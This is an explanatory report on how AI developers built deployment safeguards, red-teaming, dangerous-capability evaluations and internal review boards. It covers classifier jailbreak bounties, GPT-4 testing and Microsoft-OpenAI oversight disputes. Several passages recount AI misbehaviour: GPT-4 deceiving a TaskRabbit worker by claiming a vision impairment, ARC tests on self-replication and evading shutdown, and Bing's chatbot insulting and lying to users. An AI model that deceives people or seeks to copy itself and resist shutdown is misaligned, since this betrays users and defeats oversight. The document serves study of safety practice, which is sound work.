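| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | Monitoring without a stated target |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users a less restricted model | Approval of customers and their uses |
| Third-party environments | Document that the model meets the criteria on partners' systems too | No clear counterpart |

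To meet the standard, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers in real time. Slower systems searched stored conversations for attacks that the classifiers had missed. The company paid outsiders to report weaknesses, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new attacks, and aimed to repair its classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some blocks.

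At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's advisers had told it that building such a weapon takes a long time and many separate steps, so an attacker would need reliable help with most of them. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It was not trying to stop a user from learning a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

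### How well the classifiers work

To train a classifier, Anthropic writes a list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates example conversations of both kinds, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. In the first version, one classifier read the user's request. Another scored the answer as the model wrote it and cut the answer off if the score passed a set limit. A lower limit catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users.

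For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The researchers tested a more practical version with automated attacks instead of human ones, and it refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

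Further attacks on this design exposed 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Four of these let attackers extract answers to every test question with at least half the usual detail. Finding one took an average of 27 hours, which is a small obstacle for a determined group with the right skills.

The replacement evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A first check screens all traffic using calculations the main model has already made, so it adds very little computation. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that requires more. In a trial on real traffic, the replacement flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 500 per million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million at the earlier rate.

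Cunningham and colleagues also reduced computation more than 40-fold compared with an intermediate design. That design used about 50% more computation than the original, so the reduction from the original is nearer 27-fold. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody extracted answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert attackers had found universal jailbreaks for a slightly earlier version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

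### One model, two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave about 50 partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company later announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

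On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The classifiers also checked for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers, because this can spread a model's abilities even when nobody copies its weights. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking restrictions. Anthropic planned to offer selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the hacking restrictions.

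Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. Even allowing for sessions that contain many exchanges, this burdened users much more than the 0.05% rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, mainly because Fable 5's classifiers redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

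Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

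The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic while it was in force to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. When access returned the next day, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

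Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA in an evening or repaired every copy in under three weeks. Central control makes such quick changes possible, but it also let one government order take a product away from all its users, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic kept the two levels of access in November. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is again available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

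### Which controls changed

Developers have **continued** to keep model weights on their own servers, set usage rules and close abusive accounts. OpenAI did all three at its own discretion in 2020, and developers still do them to deal with ordinary abuse such as spam and harassment, which ASL-3 did not address.

Developers have extended both filtering and vetting. In 2021 OpenAI offered developers a filter that it considered good enough. By 2025 Anthropic had to install stronger protections once a model reached a defined level of ability, and to show that they would withstand persistent attackers. OpenAI vetted customers before they could launch anything on GPT-3, whereas Anthropic lets the public use its models and vets customers to decide who may use them without particular filters. In 2026 Anthropic made 30-day log storage compulsory for all models at or above the Mythos level.

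The practice most likely to be new is the requirement to state in advance what monitoring evidence would show that the risk was acceptable. Neither OpenAI's early accounts nor the joint principles of 2022 contain anything like it.

The 2026 release still depended heavily on Anthropic's discretion. The company had said in April that it would offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public launch in less than three months. Anthropic's launch announcement described extensive testing but did not mention a passing score set beforehand. OpenAI had not named one either when it ended the GPT-3 waiting list.

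## Outside red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

A developer can choose sensible filters and access rules only if it knows what its model can do. To find out, it can have a red team attack the model, or it can give the model fixed tasks and score the results. Scored tests of severely harmful abilities, such as planning a biological attack, are called dangerous capability evaluations. A red team can prove that a failure exists but can rarely prove that none does. A scored test produces a number that the developer can compare with the previous model's score or with a limit, but it misses whatever its designers did not think to test.

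### Early tests, 2018 to 2022

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, five years before the first scaling policy. Its specialists came from several fields and tried to think like attackers as they probed AI systems for failures. The team first looked for security flaws, and later also for harmful answers, leaks of private information and problems that arise when users mean no harm.

In 2021 OpenAI tested whether Codex, a version of GPT that it had trained on public code, could help people write malware. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the company concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to doing so. It expected more powerful models to do better and called for continued study of their abilities. For models offered through an API, it suggested controls like those it already used for GPT-3.

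The method behind this work, hazard analysis, came from safety engineering. Engineers list what could go wrong with a system, then estimate how likely and severe each hazard is. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explained that this is hard for AI models because their hazards are poorly understood. They therefore first measured what Codex could do, then used the results to work out the hazards. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It failed every test that required several processes to run safely at the same time.

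Later safety frameworks follow the same order, considering a model's abilities first, then the risks they create, then safeguards. But Khlaaf and colleagues needed a human expert to interpret the model's output, and the published conclusion about malware was a judgement, not tied to any score that would have changed OpenAI's plans.

Anthropic's early red-teaming was much larger and less specialised. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible answers, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers tested models of three sizes, each with no safety measure or with one of three.

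Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the others. The hardest to attack was a system that generated 16 answers and kept the least harmful, though often by being evasive. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on a single model, because Anthropic wanted examples to train another model to recognise harmful answers.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their study. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them reused templates to earn money faster. Reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had worked, scoring 0.32 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the training data included code. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether these workers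 could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise. OpenAI had already used experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and was about to do so on a larger scale.

### The GPT-4 red team

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4. More than 50 took part, with expertise in chemistry, biological risks, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused problems in them and partly because users were becoming interested in them.

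The experts tested several versions of GPT-4. The raw model, before any instruction training, was too awkward for them to use effectively. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had few safety measures, so testing it gave a better idea of the underlying risk. Later versions included safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI repeated the testing as it added safeguards, and its staff ran their own attacks on the launch version on 10 March 2023, days before the release.

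Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was better at drafting convincing phishing emails if the attacker supplied background on the target.

One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds for sale, and the red-teamer tried to order one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the red-teamer's home anyway, and OpenAI could not establish why. A list of exam questions for the model would not have revealed that a supplier might deliver such a compound to a home.

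OpenAI used the experts' prompts to help train GPT-4 to refuse. A second copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric. It rewarded refusals of harmful requests, but it also rewarded answers to safe ones, because the early model had refused too many of those. OpenAI also trained new classifiers to monitor use. By its own measurements, GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Some attacks still worked, including one in which the user told the model in its opening instructions to adopt an extremist's views.

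OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had higher degrees or industry experience, as well as ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies. It did not describe the exercise as a comprehensive evaluation.

OpenAI also did not publish what test result would have stopped the launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* pointed out that AI companies could mostly decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. It quoted Aviv Ovadya, one of the red-teamers, who had concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". Ovadya also wanted developers to ask which institutions a model might damage and to help build tools to defend them.

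### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

An outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested GPT-4 for a more speculative danger, the ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down if it ran on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model. ARC's test tasks included sending a phishing message to a particular person, installing an open language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

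In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that blocks automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

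ARC still concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The TaskRabbit exchange was one step in a long process that the model could not complete.

OpenAI disclosed two serious limits on ARC's testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model for the tasks, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI said that no one could reliably judge the launched product until ARC had fine-tuned and tested the final model itself, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ARC itself called the testing done so far insufficient.

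Later that year, ARC's evaluators described their methods more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether AI agents could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. *ARC Evals new report*, which summarises the work, judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get the tested versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to doing this without fine-tuning. But better prompts and supporting software made a significant difference, and a developer's own fine-tuning could too, even if it had nothing to do with replication. A reassuring result on an early version may therefore no longer hold after a few months of ordinary product work.

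### Anthropic's biology tests

On 26 July 2023, eight weeks before its RSP, Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing whether the company's model could help someone design or acquire biological weapons.

The experts first worked out which information was dangerous, how an attacker might combine it and how accurate it had to be. They then learned to get past the model's refusals, using a private interface that lacked the public product's monitoring and filters. Anthropic turned some of their knowledge into repeatable, scored tests.

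The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas the team studied, but more common in larger models. Anthropic thought the help to an attacker was probably small but growing fairly fast, and could become a real danger within two to three years. It found that changes in training reduced harmful answers and that filters, which it had already added to its public model, made it harder to collect a long chain of expert information.

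Anthropic kept the details secret because they might help an attacker, and it published no scores. Outsiders could not check how often "sometimes" meant, or what the experts counted as expert-level. Still, the project had most of the parts of a later dangerous capability evaluation: a description of the threat, experts, an unprotected model, scored tests and safeguards based on the results. It lacked a rule for when to repeat the tests and a score that would require action.

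### When the frameworks require a test

The first frameworks tied tests to "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique lets a developer get the same performance from half the computing power, using the technique with the original amount doubles the effective compute.

| Framework | Test after effective compute grows by | Other trigger |
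|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |

A developer training a model with 64 times the effective compute of its last one would test it six times under OpenAI's interval, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. The time limits account for fine-tuning and new tools, which can make a finished model more capable. Google DeepMind's commitment was also less firm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the interval as an aim, and the company planned to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

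The interval between tests is safe only if each test gives enough warning. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that only just avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below that level. Google designed its warning tests for the same sixfold gap but tested only every sixfold increase, which left no guaranteed margin if training continued during a test that took weeks. Both calculations depend on the developer being able to predict how ability grows with computing power, and dangerous abilities may not grow so smoothly.

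These schedules extended the earlier practice. OpenAI had tested several versions of GPT-4 during its development, but at times of its own choosing.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it refuses, misunderstands the task or has poor tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of ruling out these other explanations. Elicitation matters most when someone might steal the model's weights, because a thief could spend months improving the model.

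ARC's test of GPT-4 involved no fine-tuning, which was a weakness. Anthropic set a more demanding standard in its first RSP, under which evaluators should use close to the best methods they knew, including fine-tuning and software tools. They should also test a model trained to be helpful, so that refusals did not hide its abilities, and have a person read the records of failed attempts to check that the model had not failed for a trivial reason, such as getting stuck in a loop.

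The policy also turned ARC's question about replication into a test with a pass mark, and ARC's evaluators advised on the test. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One was to write a program that would spread through a small network of almost undefended computers. Another was to plant a hidden behaviour in an open language model. The model got ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. Passing at least half of the tasks, or three of the five, would trigger the policy's response.

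The test allows ten tries to make it more sensitive. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of passing. Anthropic reasoned that anyone with a model that succeeded one time in ten could probably make it far more reliable.

Other developers promised less. Google left elicitation to future work in its first framework, saying it was equipping its evaluators with better techniques. In METR's later comparison, developers left out full elicitation more often than any other element. Full elicitation is also one of the hardest commitments for an outsider to check, because nobody can prove that a better method doesn't exist.

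The RSP also extended Anthropic's existing testing practice. Anthropic's biologists had already used an unfiltered model and learned to overcome its refusals, and the RSP then required a serious attempt to elicit a model's capabilities for a test to count as valid.

### Biological weapons: from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has noted that every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk, although general-purpose language models are not specialised for biology. Developers examined this risk both before and after the frameworks, so it is a good case for comparing methods.

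Red-teamers testing GPT-4 chose a set of questions and tried to answer them with the model and with ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find hard-to-locate public information and explain it, especially to people without scientific training. GPT-4 also gave useful criticism of a user's plans for acquiring materials. But many of its answers were too vague to use, and long, multi-step answers were more likely to contain errors. The red-teamers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

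These findings were real, but a saving of "several hours" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many people took part, how many questions they answered or what the average saving was. Time saved may also be a poor measure of danger, since a novice who finds one missing step may get much closer to a weapon than an expert who saves three hours on a literature search. OpenAI also had not published a figure for how much help would be too much.

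Anthropic proposed better test designs twice in 2023. In July it called for repeated experiments to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. In September it suggested in its RSP that testers take people with a real attacker's level of expertise, give the model to only some of them, and measure the difference in success between the two groups, which is called uplift.

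Anthropic later ran small studies of this kind. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Novices with the model did somewhat better than novices without it, but even the best plan made with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

In a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use the model with its new safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's system card, the internet-only group averaged about 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged about 63%.

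| | GPT-4, 2022–23 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Model against search engines | People with the model and internet against people with the internet alone |
| Task | Questions chosen by red-teamers | A complete acquisition plan |
| Published result | Some research shortened by several hours | Average scores of about 25% and 63% |
| Use of the result | Training and safeguards, at OpenAI's discretion | Comparison with a capability threshold |

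The later result is much more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. The ratio depends heavily on the weaker group's score. If that group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed four, even if the other group's plans are perfect. Scoring written plans also leaves out the laboratory work, where inexperienced people may fail for reasons that no document can fix. And an average doesn't show whether one exceptional participant came close to a workable plan.

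Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not concluded that the model definitely had. Under Anthropic's framework, this uncertainty was a reason for more protection. That was a substantial change from GPT-4, which OpenAI launched without delay despite incomplete evidence on replication, leaving the better test for later.

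### Who gets to test

OpenAI continued to recruit outside red-teamers after it adopted its framework, and in greater numbers. For GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with over 100 people from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. This partly corrected the Western bias it had acknowledged in 2023. The red-teamers again started with early versions of the model, and OpenAI turned the risks they found into scored tests.

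Some of the growth in outside testing came from sources other than scaling policies. In its submission to the 2023 British AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described plans for independent experts to test its most capable new models, including for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, as it had promised at the White House that July. The British government then founded its AI Safety Institute, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in 2024. A government body can provide access to classified knowledge about weapons, which a private red team usually cannot.

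METR's role has changed more than its access has. When it was part of ARC, it tested GPT-4 directly, using the tools OpenAI allowed. It now also examines developers' own arguments. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and in March 2026 a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Such a review can catch faulty reasoning that a test of the model would miss. But the reviewer depends on the company for much of the evidence, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to arrange another.

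### Disputes over rushed testing

The frameworks set when tests were due but gave little guidance on how long they should last. Anthropic came closest to setting a length in its first RSP, where it expected experts to spend at least many dozens of hours red-teaming each topic before it released a more dangerous model. That minimum was less than the 150 hours its biology project had already taken.

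In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that some employees felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

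OpenAI's reply has some merit. A computer can run thousands of fixed questions overnight, and the company had begun building automatic tests while it was preparing GPT-4. But automation only speeds up testing with questions that people have already thought of. It would not have led anyone to order a chemical and check where it was delivered. If testers need two months to discover how a model can be dangerous, scoring existing questions faster is a poor substitute for that time.

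The critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. The company said that the versions were basically identical. ARC had also tested an earlier version of GPT-4, but in that case OpenAI said that the released version was better in ways that mattered to the test.

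## Internal review boards and the power to stop a release

A test that finds a danger can change a launch only if someone reads the result and has the authority to refuse colleagues who have a finished product and a launch date. Several companies set up standing groups for this job before 2023. Most had the same weakness: the people who could block a release were also responsible for getting products out.

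### Google and DeepMind

Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never named the members. Company-wide review followed in 2018. That June, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published its AI Principles, which set out aims for its AI work and some uses it would not pursue, including weapons.

By December 2018, Google had three tiers of review. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, and senior experts from around the company advised on harder cases. A council of senior executives handled the most difficult ones, including those that affected several products. Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

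Google's reviewers asked whether a use fitted the company's principles, and no fixed level of model capability triggered a review. Executives could also weigh an objection against business interests. The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Google's chatbot Bard the month before because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google launched it anyway, as an "experiment" with limited access. The reviewers' objection may have contributed to those limits.

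In 2022 DeepMind described its Institutional Review Committee as a group of leaders who met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts about releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Responsibility and Safety Council now does the committee's job, judging DeepMind's work against Google's AI Principles. Its chairs have been Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads the company's work on responsibility. DeepMind has not published a list of projects that either group turned down, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

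### Microsoft's council and standard

Microsoft had an advisory committee on AI ethics from 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI from 2019. The most senior group was the Responsible AI Council, which brought together executives and staff from research, engineering and policy. According to Microsoft, Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and head of AI, chaired the council in 2023. Product divisions had their own responsible AI leads, who worked with a vice-president and the central office.

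The council had a written rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Semafor describes the 2022 version as a 27-page document on how Microsoft would apply its principles to its products. It required teams to assess a system's likely effects and specified what Microsoft had to tell customers about the system's limits. The programme sometimes led Microsoft to withdraw products, such as tools that guessed people's emotions from their faces, which it dropped when it published the 2022 version.

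Scott's two jobs could conflict, because as head of AI he needed the technology to succeed, but as co-chair of the council he might have to hold it back. The arrangement had some merit, since a chair with that much authority can enforce a refusal. But a junior reviewer with doubts would have to persuade the executive whose project it was.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI began working together in 2019, and Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models. They also set up a shared review group, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described how the board worked in a paper dated 26 October 2023 for the UK AI Safety Summit.

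The companies had agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Their staff then prepared files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including results from red-teaming and, where appropriate, from outside testers. The board also considered what else the model might be able to do. Afterwards Microsoft reviewed each product separately, because filters and other protections built into the product could change the risk.

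Microsoft said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that it had used them on several frontier models, including GPT-4. It stressed that this was "well ahead of regulation or external commitments".

The rules of Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board are the strongest evidence that thresholds came before scaling policies. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and recruited experts to attack GPT-4 because its managers thought it wise, but under the board's rules, a model's abilities were supposed to determine whether it needed a review. If the thresholds were as old as the board, Microsoft and OpenAI were using one of the most distinctive parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy two years before its publication.

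But Microsoft's account is weak evidence that the thresholds date from 2021. Microsoft gave that year for the board's processes but gave no year for the thresholds, writing only that the companies "have together defined" them. The companies could have added the thresholds in 2022, or even in the summer of 2023, when ARC Evals was already discussing scaling policies with several parties. Microsoft also published its account five weeks after the first RSP, in reply to questions from the British government, under the heading "Responsible Capability Scaling". That heading gave the company a reason to describe an older process in the newer vocabulary.

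Former OpenAI directors and executives have confirmed under oath that the board existed, and journalists have described decisions it made in the winter of 2022. It remains unclear whether the board had a written threshold at the time. An internal document from that period that states one would settle the question.

The thresholds also constrained the companies less than those in a scaling policy. The companies kept them private, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Crossing one triggered a review but did not automatically require any particular safeguard or a halt. If the threshold had been a score of 70% on a test of laboratory knowledge and a new model had scored 75%, the board would have had to examine the model but could have approved its launch the same day. Under a policy that ties the threshold to particular safeguards, the company would need to have those in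 place before launch, even if the board had few concerns.

When Microsoft described the board, it did not name the members or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed, although they had already disagreed by then.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker*, who drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the companies' joint board.

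Microsoft's account of its Indian tests changed. In February 2023 it said that it had begun testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on "earlier models", in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). In June 2024 it initially told the *New York Times* that the tests had not used OpenAI's models, but then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed this beforehand. The breach seems well established, because Microsoft had no reason to admit to it if it was untrue.

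There is much less evidence that the test harmed anyone. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, although it resembled what journalists encountered after Bing's chatbot launched in February 2023. It is also unclear which model wrote Sydney's replies. If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had a warning of the problem more than two months before the launch.

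The joint board had no practical way to enforce its rule. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft controlled Bing, so OpenAI could object to a release but not stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that the board learned of the test but did nothing to stop the wider launch. Neither company has described any penalty.

OpenAI reportedly also warned Microsoft against launching the public version of the chatbot too early. Microsoft launched it, and within days it was insulting and lying to users. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

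This launch did follow a review. Smith said that Microsoft's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together, and the company first released the chatbot as a limited preview. The failure therefore suggests that the review was inadequate or that Microsoft wasn't willing enough to listen to its partner, whereas in India Microsoft skipped the joint review altogether.

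### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's board of directors could dismiss the chief executive, so it could have backed up the joint board, but only if it knew what the joint board had decided.

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the review board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about a test in India. Both claims come from a book by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises.

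The missing approvals are the best evidence that the joint board exercised any judgement. If it had approved only one of the three enhancements, it had either rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them, so it was not automatically approving everything. Hagey's allegation concerns what Altman told the directors and does not establish that OpenAI launched the other two enhancements without approval.

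A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, less than two weeks after Microsoft's paper for the British summit. The dispute came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had wrongly said the company's lawyers saw no need for the joint board to review the model. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, gave a similar account of what Altman had told her about a new model. Some coverage of the trial treats this episode and the Indian test of a year earlier as the same event.

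Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming Molo's facts were right, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. He still had a point, because if a chief executive can skip the review of any model he considers harmless, the review covers only the models he already worries about.

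These witnesses had reasons to think badly of Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him and then lost their own seats, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. But the witnesses testified under oath, and their accounts were consistent with one another and with Hagey's earlier reporting. Toner also gave the review process some credit, saying its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto reported from the trial.

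The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley said the board doubted that it could trust what Altman told it. Dismissing him was the strongest power the board had, but he returned within days and directors who had removed him left.

### The bodies named in the frameworks

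OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework a month later. Like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it put in writing who would examine a dangerous result and who would decide what to do about it.

| Arrangement | Who examines the risk | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Deployment Safety Board, from 2021 | Staff of Microsoft and OpenAI, then the board | The board, in principle | Not disclosed |
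| OpenAI, from December 2023 | Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Board of directors |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Staff who write reports on abilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind, from 2025 | Staff who run the tests and draft a response | Internal councils, such as the Responsibility and Safety Council | Not specified |

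In its first framework, OpenAI assigned research, testing and forecasting to the Preparedness team, which sent regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The group advised the company's leadership, and the board of directors could reverse the leadership's decisions. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group as company leaders from different departments who recommend safeguards. Management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

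The directors' right to reverse a decision gives them power over the executives who want to launch, a check missing from the joint board's design. But directors can reverse only the decisions they hear about, which was the problem in 2022. The directors who first received this right were also mostly new. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they had replaced.

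OpenAI strengthened its board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Sam Altman left the committee, and it gained explicit authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee was independent of management but not of the company, because its members still came from OpenAI's board.

Anthropic gave more of the responsibility to one person. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the RSP. Under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the role in October 2024. A named officer, unlike a committee, makes it clear whom to blame for a lapse. Kaplan's two jobs conflict much as Scott's did at Microsoft, since the chief science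 officer also wants the next model to be more capable.

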